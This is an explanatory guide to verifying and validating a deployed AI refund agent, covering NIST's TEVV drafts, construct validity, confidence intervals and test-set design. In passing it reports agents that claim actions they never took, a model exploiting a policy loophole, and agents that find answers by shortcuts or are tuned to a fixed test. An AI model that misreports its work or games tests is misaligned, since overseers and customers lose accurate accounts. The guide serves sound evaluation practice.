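# Verifying and Validating AI Systems in Deployment: How to Show That They Work

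## What testing, evaluation, verification and validation mean for an AI system

An organisation uses testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV) to show that an AI system does its job. Most of the vocabulary comes from earlier engineering work on aircraft, medical devices and ordinary software. TEVV has become more pressing with AI agents, which use a language model to take actions, such as sending a payment or changing a record, as well as to write text. An agent can write a message confirming a refund without having issued the refund.

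For example, a hypothetical shop receives 10,000 refund requests a month and gives them to an AI agent. For each request, the agent reads the customer's message, looks up the order and the refund policy, and then pays the refund, refuses it, or hands the case to a member of staff.

### The four terms

The definitions come from the *Outline* (2025), a plan for a future standard on TEVV. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published it in July 2025 and still listed it as a draft outline a year later.

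Evaluation is the general term for using a defined and documented method to determine whether, or how far, a system meets a set of criteria. By this definition, a company evaluates rival vendors when it scores them against its written needs, but an engineer does not evaluate a system just by trying a few prompts and coming away impressed.

Verification and validation are both kinds of evaluation, and NIST takes their definitions from ISO 9000, the international standard for quality management vocabulary. Verification checks that what the developers made meets its specification. Validation checks that the product meets the requirements of its intended use. A tester can verify a system with only the specification, but has to know the use case, the setting and the organisation's needs to validate it. Engineers often shorten verification to "Are we building the system right?" and validation to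 "Are we building the right system?", questions that *Parking Space Ground Truth Test Automation by Artificial Intelligence* (2025) repeats in its account of another ISO standard.

Testing is one method of evaluation, which measures a characteristic by a strictly specified, repeatable procedure. The shop might score the agent on 500 stored requests with known answers, or send it a thousand requests at once to measure its performance under load. Customer interviews can also inform an evaluation, but they are not tests. The same test can serve verification or validation, depending on where its cases and correct answers come from.

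Other sources define these terms differently. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) uses verification as the broader term and treats testing as part of it. *Real-World AI Evaluation* (2026) defines TEVV as a single framework for determining both that a technology meets its specification and that it suffices for its intended use. NIST is still asking for comments on the definitions in its draft of *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026). Readers who see "verified" in a vendor's report should look for the specification the vendor verified against.

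### An agent that passes verification and fails validation

Suppose the shop's specification has three rules. The agent pays when the carrier recorded a delivery within the last 30 days and the customer asks for no more than the order total. It refuses when either condition fails. It hands the request over when it cannot find the order. The developer runs the agent on 500 stored requests, and it follows the rules in 495 of them. That is 99%, above the pass mark of 98%, so the agent passes verification.

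Once the agent is deployed, about 8% of the requests concern parcels that never arrived. A lost parcel has no delivery record, so the first condition fails and the agent refuses the refund, as the specification requires. Each month, it denies refunds to 800 customers who paid for goods they never received. Testing it against the same specification with 5,000 stored requests instead of 500 would only give a more precise estimate of how faithfully it follows a bad rule. Somebody has to compare its decisions with what the shop wants refunds to achieve.

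A system can also fail a test and still meet the user's needs. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes a simulated flight-booking task in which Claude Opus 4.5, one of the company's own models, found a loophole in the airline's policy. The model failed the task as written but got the customer a better result. An airline might have been less pleased with that result, so validation depends on whose needs the system is meant to meet.

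### The model and the system around it

Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, reviewed how academic papers, standards and regulations use the terms "model" and "system", found the usage muddled, and proposed clearer definitions. They define a model as trained parameters and an architecture, and a system as the model plus other components, including an interface that handles inputs and outputs. In the refund agent, the model is a very large set of numbers, probably rented from a developer that knows nothing about the shop. The system adds the written instructions (the prompt), the tools for looking up orders and making payments, the order database, the policy text and the code that connects them. This definition excludes customers and staff, but they are part of the setting in which the system has to work.

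The distinction between a model and the system built on it has mattered in court. Chinese prosecutors brought a case against the developers of the chatbot application AlienChat for producing obscene material. According to Sun and colleagues, the court faulted the system's developers rather than the underlying model because it found that the system's own components had elicited the output.

A good model score is therefore evidence about only one component, and faults in the rest of the system can spoil the result unnoticed. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (El Filali and Bedar, 2026) lists faults that raise no error message. The software may wrap the instructions in a format the model did not train on, or use a different sampling temperature (the setting that controls how random the output is). The server may also cut off the end of a long prompt. If the shop's policy text is there,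 the agent will decide cases without the exceptions in its input. For such reasons, Anthropic treats any evaluation of an agent as an evaluation of the model and its harness (the surrounding code that feeds it inputs and carries out its tool calls) together.

A benchmark's tasks may also differ from the job the system will do. In *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences up to 2024. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks, and only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. One of the paper's examples is a mathematics exam that forbids calculators and so uses numbers that make the arithmetic easy. A high score on it does not predict how well a model will handle larger numbers. Newer benchmarks for agents are closer to real work, but even a perfect general benchmark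 of refund handling would not include this shop's policy or its share of lost parcels.

### Why AI is harder to verify than ordinary software

The first difficulty is specifying what counts as correct. Sifakis (2026), in *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems*, separates systems by whether a correct output can be defined mathematically. It can be for a controller that turns a measured distance into a speed command. When a system takes in and produces language, a person usually has to interpret the output before calling it right or wrong. The refund agent has requirements of both kinds. Code can compare the amount paid with the order total, but deciding whether "it came apart in my hands" describes a faulty product or a careless customer takes interpretation. NIST accepts that some requirements will never become precise enough to verify.

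Results also vary between runs. A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so an agent can succeed at a task in one trial (one attempt) and fail in the next. El Filali and Bedar give the example of an agent that succeeds at a task 70% of the time. If the trials are independent, the chance of at least one success in three is about 97%, and the chance of three successes in a row is 0.7³, or 34.3%. The 97% figure suits a programmer who can choose the best of three drafts, while the 34.3% figure suits a shop whose customers each get one attempt.

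An average success rate also doesn't show whether an agent fails on the same tasks each time. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measure this consistency separately in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. They run each task several times, compute (2p − 1)² from its success rate p, and average the results over all tasks. The value is 1 for a task the agent always passes or always fails, and 0 for a task it passes half the time. Two agents can therefore both be right in 50% of trials but differ in consistency. If one always solves the same half of the tasks, its consistency is 1, and the shop can send the other half to staff. If the other has a 50% chance of passing each task, its consistency is 0, and the shop can't tell which tasks to send to staff. Across 15 models released over 24 months, Rabanser and colleagues found that accuracy had risen much faster than their overall measure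 of reliability, which combines consistency with robustness to small changes and the ability to predict failure.

With ordinary software, engineers can also check the parts first and then the connections between them. This works badly when one part is a large model. NIST points out that it is hard to reason about how a model's behaviour will affect the components that depend on it, and that the training data are often unavailable or too extensive to review. In addition, the developer understands the model but does not know how it will be applied, while the deployer (the organisation that puts it to use) knows the application but has little insight into the model.

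Testers of conventional code can count how many statements or branches their tests have exercised. Sifakis argues that AI has no meaningful equivalent of this measure, because exercising every neuron in a network would not show that the tests had covered the situations that matter. Testers also cannot safely assume that a system that passes the hardest cases will pass easier ones, since AI driving agents in experiments have handled a difficult scenario but failed a simpler version of it.

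Finally, results go out of date, because the shop may start selling gift cards or the developer may replace the model. As *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) explains, testing before release establishes performance within a stated range of operating conditions, and monitoring in the field determines whether that evidence still holds.

### Why formal proof does not reach large models

For some software, engineers can do better than testing by using formal verification, which proves mathematically that a property holds for every input in a defined set. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) defines the task for a neural network *f* as showing that, for all inputs *x* in a set *X*, the output *f(x)* has property *ψ*. Researchers most often study local robustness, which requires an image classifier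 to give the same label to every image that differs from a given one by less than a small amount. The verifier looks for a counterexample, and showing that none exists proves the property.

This takes a lot of computation even for small networks. For networks with ReLU units, a simple and common type of artificial neuron, the problem is NP-complete, and methods that guarantee an answer can take time that grows exponentially with the size of the network. Memory is also a constraint. Vorobyov and Ilyushin split the work across two graphics processors, but the networks they tested were still modest, such as classifiers of handwritten digits and small photographs. General-purpose software verifiers reach their limit sooner. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) puts that limit at networks of 64 to 512 neurons.

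An AI system that accepts text has an enormous number of possible inputs. In *From Transformers to Weighted Automata*, Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026) note that the number of possible texts grows exponentially with their length, and that a verifier which can only query the model must, in the worst case, try them all. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), there are about 10⁴⁷ possible messages of just ten tokens, and a customer's complaint can easily run to a hundred. Agarwal and colleagues try to avoid this exhaustive search by approximating the network with a simpler mathematical machine that older methods can analyse, but their reduction covers only a single-layer transformer.

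A proof also needs a property stated in mathematical form, and "the customer got a fair decision" is not stated that way. More computing power would not remove this obstacle. NIST concludes that formal verification of large models is "not generally achievable".

The shop could formally verify parts of the code around the model. According to *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026), the frontier models of late 2025 crossed a threshold in writing formal proofs, and their proofs don't have to be taken on trust because a proof checker rejects any that are wrong. The shop could use such a model with a proof checker to prove that its payment function never pays more than the order total and never pays twice for one order, whatever the model making the decisions outputs. That would limit the damage from a bad decision, but the shop would still have to rely on tests to find bad decisions,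 and tests cannot prove that none remain.

### Two things to check after each run

When the agent finishes a case, the shop needs to know whether the right thing happened and whether the product is good. State verification answers the first question by checking the affected records. Anthropic distinguishes the transcript, the full record of a run, from the outcome, the final state of the environment. An agent may close with "Your flight has been booked", but the outcome is whether the database holds a reservation. The shop therefore checks whether the payment ledger shows one payment, of the right amount, to the right customer. If the agent reports a refund and the ledger has none, the run is a false success.

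Output review addresses the second question by judging what the agent produced, in this case its message to the customer. People, fixed rules or a second language model (an LLM judge) can do the judging. In Anthropic's sample evaluation for a refund agent, code confirms that the ticket is resolved and the refund processed, while a model scores whether the agent showed empathy, explained the resolution clearly and kept to the policy it had looked up. An agent can pass the first check and fail the second, for example by paying the right amount but quoting the wrong deadline for returning the goods.

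Neither check will catch the lost-parcel cases if it relies on the shop's written rules. The ledger shows no payment, which matches the refusal, and the message explains the policy accurately. Both checks need a better standard of what is right than those rules.

### The basic measurements

That standard is the ground truth, the reference answer against which a tester scores a result. Suppose the shop draws 200 requests at random from the agent's first month, and experienced staff use the carrier's records to decide what each customer should have received. The agent's decision matches theirs in 180 cases. Of the 20 wrong decisions, 16 are refusals over lost parcels and 4 are other mistakes. Ground truth can be wrong too, and El Filali and Bedar note that label errors in common benchmarks penalise models for correct answers.

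The agent was right in 90% of the sample, but another 200 requests would have given a slightly different figure. A confidence interval expresses that uncertainty. For a proportion *p* from *n* cases, the usual approximation for a 95% interval is *p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). Here that is 0.90 ± 0.042, or about 86% to 94%. If the shop drew many samples and calculated an interval from each, about 95 in 100 of those intervals would contain the true rate. At 10,000 requests a month, the interval corresponds to roughly 600 to 1,400 wrong decisions. The interval accounts only for random variation between samples, not for mistakes in the ground truth or changes the following month.

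Sensitivity and specificity describe how well a checker tells wrong decisions from right ones. Say a colleague reviews the same 200 decisions without seeing the reference answers and flags those that look wrong.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Right decisions | 9 | 171 | 180 |

Sensitivity is the share of wrong decisions that the reviewer flags, here 15 of 20, or 75%. Specificity is the share of right decisions that the reviewer passes, here 171 of 180, or 95%. At these rates, over a full month with 1,000 wrong decisions, the reviewer would miss 250 of them and raise 450 false alarms, so more than a third of the flags would be mistaken. The sensitivity estimate is also uncertain because it rests on only 20 cases. Wilson's formula, which suits small counts better than the approximation above, gives an interval of about 53% to 89%.

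A measurement can also be unreliable, if repeating it gives different results, or invalid, if it does not measure what it is supposed to. (Rabanser and colleagues instead use "reliability" to describe the agent's own behaviour.) Bean and colleagues use the term "construct validity" for how far a benchmark score supports claims about the thing the benchmark is meant to represent. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) stresses that reliability is not the final goal, since a reliable benchmark may still measure the wrong thing.

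Two reviewers who judge the refund agent strictly by the written policy would agree with each other on nearly every case, so their verdicts would be highly reliable. But both would pass all 16 mistaken lost-parcel refusals, so they could find at most 4 of the 20 wrong decisions, a sensitivity of no more than 20%.

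## Stating the intended function and the pass mark

The mistake about lost parcels is in the refund rules themselves, so the shop has to write down what refunds are for before it decides how to score the agent. For some systems, the law also requires such a statement. NIST proposes this order in its outline for a TEVV standard, where an organisation sets out its objectives, derives requirements from them, and then picks methods that can show whether the system meets those requirements.

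### From a purpose to something checkable

If the agent's purpose is "handle refunds well", two people could watch it for a month and disagree about whether it had done so. A more precise purpose for the shop is "every customer with a right to a refund gets it, and nobody else does". Under this wording, the agent should refund customers whose parcels were lost, since a customer who paid and received nothing has a right to the money whatever the delivery record shows.

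The shop then has to decide where the agent's task begins and ends. If it ends with a decision, a payment that bounces is someone else's failure. The shop could instead require that the customer has the money and an accurate message, so that a bounced payment counts against the agent. This standard is harder to meet and closer to what customers care about.

The agent's users include customers and the staff who receive its hand-overs. To save the staff work, a hand-over must include the order, the carrier's record and a note of what is unclear.

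Operating conditions are the circumstances in which the shop expects the agent to work, such as the languages customers write in, the size of orders and the data the agent can reach. If the carrier's tracking service is down, for example, the agent can't tell a lost parcel from a late one. In *Framing the Risk Management Framework*, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) summarizes actions that NIST suggests. These include measuring a system before deployment in conditions similar to the expected ones and documenting any differences. They also include regular tests in "non-optimized conditions". For the shop, that means requests with typing errors, missing order numbers and three complaints in one message.

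Some requests should go to a person even when the agent could produce an answer, because a mistake would be expensive or the facts are missing. The shop has to list these cases. It also needs to limit how many requests the agent hands over, since an agent could avoid all wrong decisions by passing every request to staff, but it would then do no useful work.

Finally, the shop should decide what to compare the agent with. An agent that gets 95% of requests right is worse than the present staff if they get 98% right, but better if they get 88% right. A shop that already uses an automatic system should compare the agent with that system. For a new service, such as answering complaints that the shop used to ignore, the comparison is with having no system at all. The shop should score the alternative on the same kind of requests and against the same reference answers. Otherwise it will compare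 the agent's measured error rate with a belief that staff hardly ever make mistakes.

Part of a system's purpose may be hard to express as a measurable pass mark. NIST's example is user satisfaction, which an organisation can break into finer metrics that suit automated tests or leave as an abstract concept. User interviews can help assess the abstract concept, though NIST warns that they may introduce more subjectivity.

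### NIST's TEVV-Athlon framework

According to *Real-World AI Evaluation*, many organisations' policies already require TEVV, but few organisations can produce evidence about their systems in deployment. In August 2026 NIST published a draft of the TEVV-Athlon framework (NIST AI 200-2), a method for getting from objectives to evidence. Each organisation uses the framework to build its own evaluation, and the American National Standards Institute contrasts this with one-size-fits-all tests in its notice *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026).

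Marks (2026) describes the method's four stages in *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist*. In "articulate and organize", the organisation states its objectives and arranges the evaluation around them. In "define and construct", it decides what to measure and how. In "apply and measure", it takes the measurements, and in "synthesize and interrogate", it works out what the results mean for its decision.

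The finished assessment is called a TEVV-Athlon. It tests the system through Events and Tools, which produce data on Blocks. The Blocks relate to the concepts that the organisation wants to measure. NIST's draft gives one example, and the refund agent can serve as another. On a plain reading of the terms, the shop's concept might be the correctness of decisions, with one Block for lost parcels and another for damaged goods. An Event could be a run of several hundred stored requests through the agent, or a week in which staff and the agent decide the same live requests separately. The Tools might include a script that compares payments with the reference answers and a short questionnaire for customers.

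Suppose the agent then gets 97% of the damaged-goods requests right, but the test included only twelve lost parcels. At the last stage, the shop could decide to let the agent handle damaged goods and leave lost parcels to staff until it has more test cases. Marks, an adviser on governance, risk and compliance, thinks a good evaluation may well produce an uncomfortable answer like this, with good evidence for some conditions and too little for others.

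He worries that organisations will turn the framework into another checklist and report that a system has "passed TEVV". Before relying on any results, he would want four questions answered: what the organisation was trying to learn, why it chose these measurements, what assumptions or limitations affected them, and what it left untested. Answering the last question honestly would have exposed the lost parcels.

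However, this flexibility means two organisations could run TEVV-Athlons on the same agent and get results that nobody can compare, and one that sets itself easy objectives will meet them. The framework helps an organisation that wants to know whether its system works, but it is much weaker protection against one that only wants a certificate.

The comment period closed on October 6, 2026. In early December, NIST's *SI measurement and evaluation* page listed no revised or final version among its news. Giella (2026) reports in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that a September executive order told agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence", or "SI". On November 9, NIST (2026) released a draft on attacks against machine learning as an "SI Report" numbered SP 2400-102. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven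 Uplift* (2026), which announced another evaluation draft for comment on November 24, also uses the new wording. The final framework may therefore appear under a new title and number.

### Construct validity

Choosing what to measure is the hardest part of this work. A construct is a theoretical quantity that, unlike a person's height, nobody can measure directly. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* treats a language model's capabilities, such as mathematical reasoning, as constructs. The quality of the shop's refund decisions is also a construct. The shop can observe only indicators of it, and construct validity concerns whether those indicators support the claim the shop wants to make.

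Bean and colleagues list several aspects of validity that the shop can apply to its test of 500 stored requests. A test has content validity if it includes everything important, so a set without lost parcels lacks it. A test has ecological validity if it resembles the real setting. Stored requests are single messages, while live customers write back and argue. A test has predictive validity if this month's score predicts next month's results.

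Convergent validity means that different measures of the same thing tend to agree. Models that do well on one benchmark of mathematical reasoning, for example, should tend to do well on others. For the refund agent, versions that score well on the stored requests should also produce fewer complaints that managers uphold. Discriminant validity means that a score does not simply follow something other than what it is meant to measure. If a reviewer's marks rise with the length and politeness of the agent's messages whether or not the decision was right, the marks lack discriminant validity as a measure of correct decisions.

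Bean and colleagues studied how well the makers of language-model benchmarks do all this. From 46,114 papers at six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024, they kept the 2,189 that mentioned benchmarks and language models in the title or abstract. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, narrowed these to 522, and the 29 expert reviewers chose 445 of them. The reviewers answered 21 questions about each paper, covering what the benchmark was meant to measure, the tasks, the scoring and the claims.

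Most papers (78.2%) defined what they meant to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions were of contested concepts, such as "harmlessness". Only 53.4% of papers offered evidence that their benchmark was valid, and 32.4% compared the results with a human baseline. For convenience, 12.3% took all their test items from readily accessible datasets, and another 27.0% took some. For scoring, 81.3% used exact matching, which gives credit only when an answer is identical to the reference, and 40.7% used no other method. Exact matching would work for the amount of a refund but not for the agent's explanation of it.

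The percentages are approximate, because when two reviewers read the same 46 papers, their agreement averaged 0.524 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. The review also leaves out benchmarks that industry laboratories released without peer review, and it stops before the agent benchmarks of 2025 and 2026. But the gaps are too wide for reviewer disagreement to explain, and nearly every paper had at least one weakness.

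The paper's worked example is GSM8K, a widely used set of school mathematics problems. Bean and colleagues judge it generally valid for measuring performance on such problems, but they are more cautious about treating the scores as evidence of "logical reasoning". They note that models do markedly worse on new questions of the same kind, probably because the original questions had leaked into training data.

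Two of the eight recommendations apply directly to deployers. The first is to measure only the target. If the agent must reply in a strict data format, a missing bracket can make a correct refund decision fail the test, so the shop should test formatting separately and allow retries. The second is to read the failures. If most of them are formatting errors, the score is a poor measure of the agent's refund decisions.

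### Why the error rate is a poor pass mark

Even a valid count of errors gives every error the same weight. Suppose the shop is choosing between two agents. A wrong payment costs the shop 60 on average, because it rarely gets the money back, and a wrong refusal costs 25 in complaint handling and lost business. If both error rates are measured as shares of all requests, each agent's expected cost per request is 60 times its rate of wrong payments plus 25 times its rate of wrong refusals.

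| | Wrong payments | Wrong refusals | All errors | Cost per request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 1% | 3% | 4% | 0.60 + 0.75 = 1.35 |
| Agent B | 2% | 1% | 3% | 1.20 + 0.25 = 1.45 |

Agent A makes 400 errors a month and Agent B makes 300, but A costs the shop 1,000 less. A pass mark based only on the error rate would favour the more expensive agent.

This result depends heavily on the two cost figures. Agent A is cheaper only while a wrong payment costs more than twice as much as a wrong refusal. With wrong payments at 60, Agent B becomes cheaper once a wrong refusal costs more than 30. At 35, for example, Agent A would cost 1.65 and Agent B 1.55. The shop can look up what it loses on a wrong payment, but its figure of 25 for a wrong refusal includes a guess about how many customers never come back. It should therefore report the break-even point along with the cheaper agent. The difference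 in cost is also small compared with sampling error. If the shop tested the two agents on separate samples and observed exactly these rates, it would need about 50,000 requests for each before a 95% interval for the difference excluded zero.

A more serious objection to using the shop's own costs is that a wrongly refused customer loses the price of the goods, and that loss doesn't appear in the shop's accounts unless the customer complains or leaves. Agent A wrongly refuses 300 customers a month, compared with 100 for Agent B. If the purpose is to give a refund to every customer who has a right to one, the shop should include some of the customer's loss in the 25 or set a separate limit on wrong refusals. Somebody still has to judge how to account for the customer's loss, though cost weighting makes that judgement visible.

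### Choosing the acceptance criteria

The simplest criterion is an absolute threshold, such as 95% of requests handled correctly. It is easy to explain and stays fixed. But if the present staff get 91% right, it could exclude an agent that would do better than they do, and if they get 98% right, it could allow one that does worse.

The alternative is non-inferiority, a criterion used in drug trials. The agent may perform worse than the present process, but by no more than a margin fixed in advance. Suppose staff get 96% right and the shop will accept a loss of up to 2 percentage points in return for faster answers. A test puts the agent 0.5 points behind, with a 95% interval from 1.7 points behind to 0.7 ahead. The agent passes because the worst end of the interval is within the margin. If a smaller test gave the same central estimate but an interval from 3 points behind to 2 ahead, the shop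 could not pass the agent.

A non-inferiority test can let performance decline gradually when the shop keeps replacing its system. If each new version may be 2 points worse than the last, three replacements can take the service from 96% to 90% without any version failing the test. An absolute floor prevents this, so it makes sense to use both a floor and a non-inferiority margin.

An average score can also hide poor performance on one type of request. *Paradigms of AI Evaluation* (2025) describes the central goal of TEVV as assurance, meaning bounds or guarantees on a minimum or average level of performance under various conditions. Suppose a revised agent handles 65% of lost-parcel requests correctly and 98% of everything else. Lost parcels are 8% of requests, so its overall score is 0.08 × 65% + 0.92 × 98%, or 95.4%. The agent passes a 95% threshold even though it gives the wrong answer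 to 280 of the 800 customers who report lost parcels each month.

The shop can guard against this by setting a minimum for each important group of requests or customers. The NIST actions that EPIC lists include breaking results down by characteristics such as age, ethnicity, ability and region. A shop that doesn't record most of these can start with the type of request and the language of the message. It should choose a few groups beforehand and make sure the test has enough cases from each. If it splits the results twenty ways and looks at the worst, some group will look bad by chance.

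Criteria should also be stricter where the consequences are worse. The shop can correct a wrong refusal by paying a week late, but it usually can't recover money sent to a fraudster. That justifies a lower limit for wrong payments than for errors in general. With only the 95% criterion, errors could cost up to 3.00 per request if all of them were wrong payments. Limiting wrong payments to 2% of requests lowers that maximum to 0.02 × 60 + 0.03 × 25, or 1.95. A few failures, such as paying twice for one order, are never acceptable, and the shop should block them in the payment code.

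### Late criteria and convenient measures

The most common way to spoil a pass mark is to choose it after seeing the results. If an agent scores 93.4% in a pilot and the launch date is near, a manager might decide that 93% was a reasonable target all along. A subtler way is to keep the pass mark but change which cases count. The team might drop twelve failures as "unfair" without checking the successes for equally unfair cases, raising the score above 95%.

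Sometimes the team is right that a case was unfair, because reference answers do contain mistakes. The team should then correct the answer key, both for cases the system passed and for those it failed, write down the reason, and run the revised test on fresh requests. Dating and signing the original criteria makes it obvious when somebody has skipped these steps.

The other common mistake is measuring whatever the software already counts. The shop's helpdesk system probably reports how many tickets the agent closed, how quickly it closed them, and how many customers wrote back. All three figures improve if the agent promptly refuses every request in a tone that discourages replies. They are useful for planning staff time, but they are a very poor measure of whether customers got the refunds they were owed.

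A good measure can also stop being one when it becomes a target. Marks points out that the draft discusses this problem, known as Goodhart's law. If the developer adjusts the prompt every week until the agent passes the same 500 requests, the score will rise faster than the service improves. Marks reports that NIST recommends using several complementary approaches and including real-world testing. GovCIO Media & Research's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated* describes ARIA, a NIST evaluation programme that similarly combines model testing with red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system fail) and field trials.

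### A specification for the refund agent

The shop's specification fits on one page. The figures are invented, and another shop with different costs would choose others.

| Item | What the shop fixes before testing |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Every customer with a right to a refund gets it, and nobody else does. |
| Task | Read the message, check the order, the carrier's record and the policy, then pay, refuse or hand over. The task ends when the payment records are right and the customer has an accurate message. |
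| Right to a refund | The customer asks within 30 days of delivery, or the parcel has no delivery record 14 days after dispatch. The refund never exceeds the order total. |
| Users | Customers, and the refund staff who receive hand-overs. |
| Operating conditions | About 10,000 requests a month, by email or web form, in English or Spanish, with the order database and carrier records available. |
| Cases to hand over | Order not found; claim above 300; records that conflict or are unavailable; signs of fraud; an injury or a legal threat; a customer who asks for a person. |
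| Comparison | Present staff, on the same requests and against the same reference answers. Staff now get 96% right. |
| "Handled correctly" | The agent's decision, the payment records and the message all agree with the reference answer, which two experienced staff settle from the full records and the purpose above. Deciding a case on the hand-over list counts as an error. Handing over any other case does not, but it uses up the hand-over limit. |
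| Main criterion | At least 95% of requests handled correctly, with an allowance for sampling error. |
| Against present staff | No more than 2 percentage points worse. |
| Costly errors | Wrong payments on no more than 2% of requests. |
| Groups | At least 90% handled correctly among lost parcels, among all other requests, and in each language. |
| Hand-overs | No more than 15% of requests. |
| Never | A payment above the order total, or a second payment for the same order. The payment code blocks both. |
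| Changes | The head of customer service signs and dates this page before testing starts. Any later change needs a written reason and fresh test cases. |

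## Testing before release: which cases and how many

To test the agent against its specification, the shop needs a set of requests with known right answers. The score measures how well the agent handles the kinds of requests in the set, and a larger set makes the score more precise.

### Building the test set

Most of the set should be a random sample of real requests, because the main criterion concerns the requests customers send. The shop draws 400 from the past three months, and two experienced staff decide the right answer to each. If staff picked the cases by hand, they would probably choose clear or memorable ones, and the score would be based on a mix of requests that never occurs in practice. The messages should stay as customers wrote them, including typing errors.

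A random sample contains few rare cases. Lost parcels are 8% of requests, so about 32 of the 400 will concern them. If one request in 2,000 mentions an injury, the sample will probably contain none, yet the agent must hand every such case to staff. A full year's records would contain about 60 such requests, which the shop can find and add. Staff have to write their own cases for dangers with no past examples, such as a type of fraud they have only read about. Invented cases help to find faults, but a score on them doesn't show how often the agent will fail in practice.

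Added cases also distort the overall score unless the shop weights them. Suppose it adds 168 lost parcels to the 32 in the sample, and the agent handles 170 of these 200 correctly (85%) and 357 of the other 368 requests correctly (97%). Counting all 568 cases equally gives 92.8%, which is too low because lost parcels make up 35% of the set but only 8% of real requests. Weighting each group by its real share gives 0.08 × 85% + 0.92 × 97%, or 96.0%.

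The set also needs cases in which the agent should not pay, or should not decide at all. An agent that pays everyone would pass a test made up of only valid claims. Pairs of cases that fall just either side of a rule are especially useful, such as requests made 30 and 31 days after delivery, claims for 299 and 301, or parcels missing for 15 days and for five. An agent that has only learned to favour customers will treat both cases in a pair the same way.

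Finally, the shop can vary cases it already has. When Rabanser and colleagues tested AI agents on two benchmarks, they wrote five rewordings of each task's instructions, made tool calls fail with a probability of 0.2, and changed the names and data formats that the tools used. The shop could reword 50 of its requests and make the carrier's tracking service unavailable in some of them. Rewording a request doesn't change the right decision, so staff don't have to make it again. The right decision may change if the tracking record is missing, because the agent should then hand the case over.

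### Keeping the answers away from the agent

A developer improves an agent by running it on cases, reading the failures and changing the prompt. After a few rounds, the prompt fits those cases better than it fits new ones. The shop should therefore give the developer one set to work with and hold back the 400 sampled requests for the release decision. All messages from one customer should go in the same set, or the developer may see a complaint whose follow-up is in the held-back set. The held-back set becomes a less reliable test each time it is used, because the developer learns from each pass or failure. With 10,000 new requests a month, the shop can easily replace it.

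Stored requests can also leak the answer through the shop's order database, which by the time of the test shows how staff settled each case. An agent that looks up the order can find the refund and copy the decision, so the test copy of the database has to show each order as it stood when the customer wrote. Public benchmarks have a similar problem when the agent can browse the web, and Rabanser and colleagues mention looking up answers online as one of the shortcuts agents take.

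Contamination happens earlier, when the training data includes the test questions or close copies of them. It probably caused the inflated GSM8K scores. Bean and colleagues recommend that benchmark designers prepare for contamination. The shop's private requests are safer than public questions unless the shop has let a vendor train on its past correspondence. It should ask the vendor about this and prefer requests that arrived after the model's training ended.

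Some organisers never release their test data. NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*, a voluntary programme, tests models on hidden data in an isolated environment, though its first tasks concern quantum dots, genomics and video rather than office work. But keeping methods, code and data private makes it harder for others to scrutinise an evaluation or build on it, as Ghosh (2026) argues in *How to build and maintain an agentic evaluation*. The shop can reduce this problem by documenting its method in full and showing outsiders its retired cases, with customers' details removed, while keeping the current ones hidden.

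### What a public benchmark can add

Running a public benchmark takes much less work than settling hundreds of reference answers. NIST covers such testing in AI 800-2, a draft guide to automated benchmark evaluations of language models and agents. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced the draft in January 2026 and invited comments until March 31. As of early December, the responsible NIST centre's news list showed no final version.

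The draft divides the work into defining objectives and selecting benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. NIST accepts that automated benchmarks cannot meet every objective, but considers them particularly useful to organisations short of time, expertise or resources. The shop is one such organisation, and if it is choosing among six models, it can use a customer-service benchmark to rule out the weakest before anyone builds an agent around them.

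*Best Practice*, from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, builds on the NIST draft and gives more detailed advice on choosing a benchmark. The network's members are nine countries and the European Union, and the document is for third-party evaluators. It advises them to read the test items where possible, write down what each benchmark measures, and check how many items it has and whether models may have trained on them. It also advises them to avoid saturated benchmarks, on which the best models all score too highly to be told apart. The network warns that automating grading can push evaluators towards whatever a machine can easily score.

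A published score may also come from conditions unlike the shop's. Evaluators measuring the upper limit of a model's capability may adjust the prompts over several runs to get its best performance. The network considers this legitimate for that purpose, but for a customer-facing application it recommends prompts, interactions and tasks that resemble real use.

Even a high score on a public benchmark can't replace the shop's own test, but a low score can help rule out a model. For example, a model that repeatedly breaks a fictional airline's written rules in a benchmark is a poor candidate for applying a shop's rules.

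### How many cases

Suppose the agent handles 384 of the 400 sampled requests correctly, which is 96%. Wilson's formula gives an interval with the limits

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*),

where *p* is the observed rate, *n* is the number of cases and *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence. Here the interval runs from about 93.6% to 97.5%. The true rate could well be 94%, so the test has not shown that the agent handles at least 95% of requests correctly.

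The shop's specification allows for sampling error but doesn't specify whether an agent passes only if the whole interval lies at or above 95%, or fails only if the whole interval lies below 95%. Out of 400 answers, the agent needs 389 correct to pass under the first rule and 372 under the second. The first rule requires evidence that the agent is good enough, rather than just a lack of evidence that it isn't, which suits an agent that moves money. The head of customer service should write the chosen rule into the specification before anyone sees a score.

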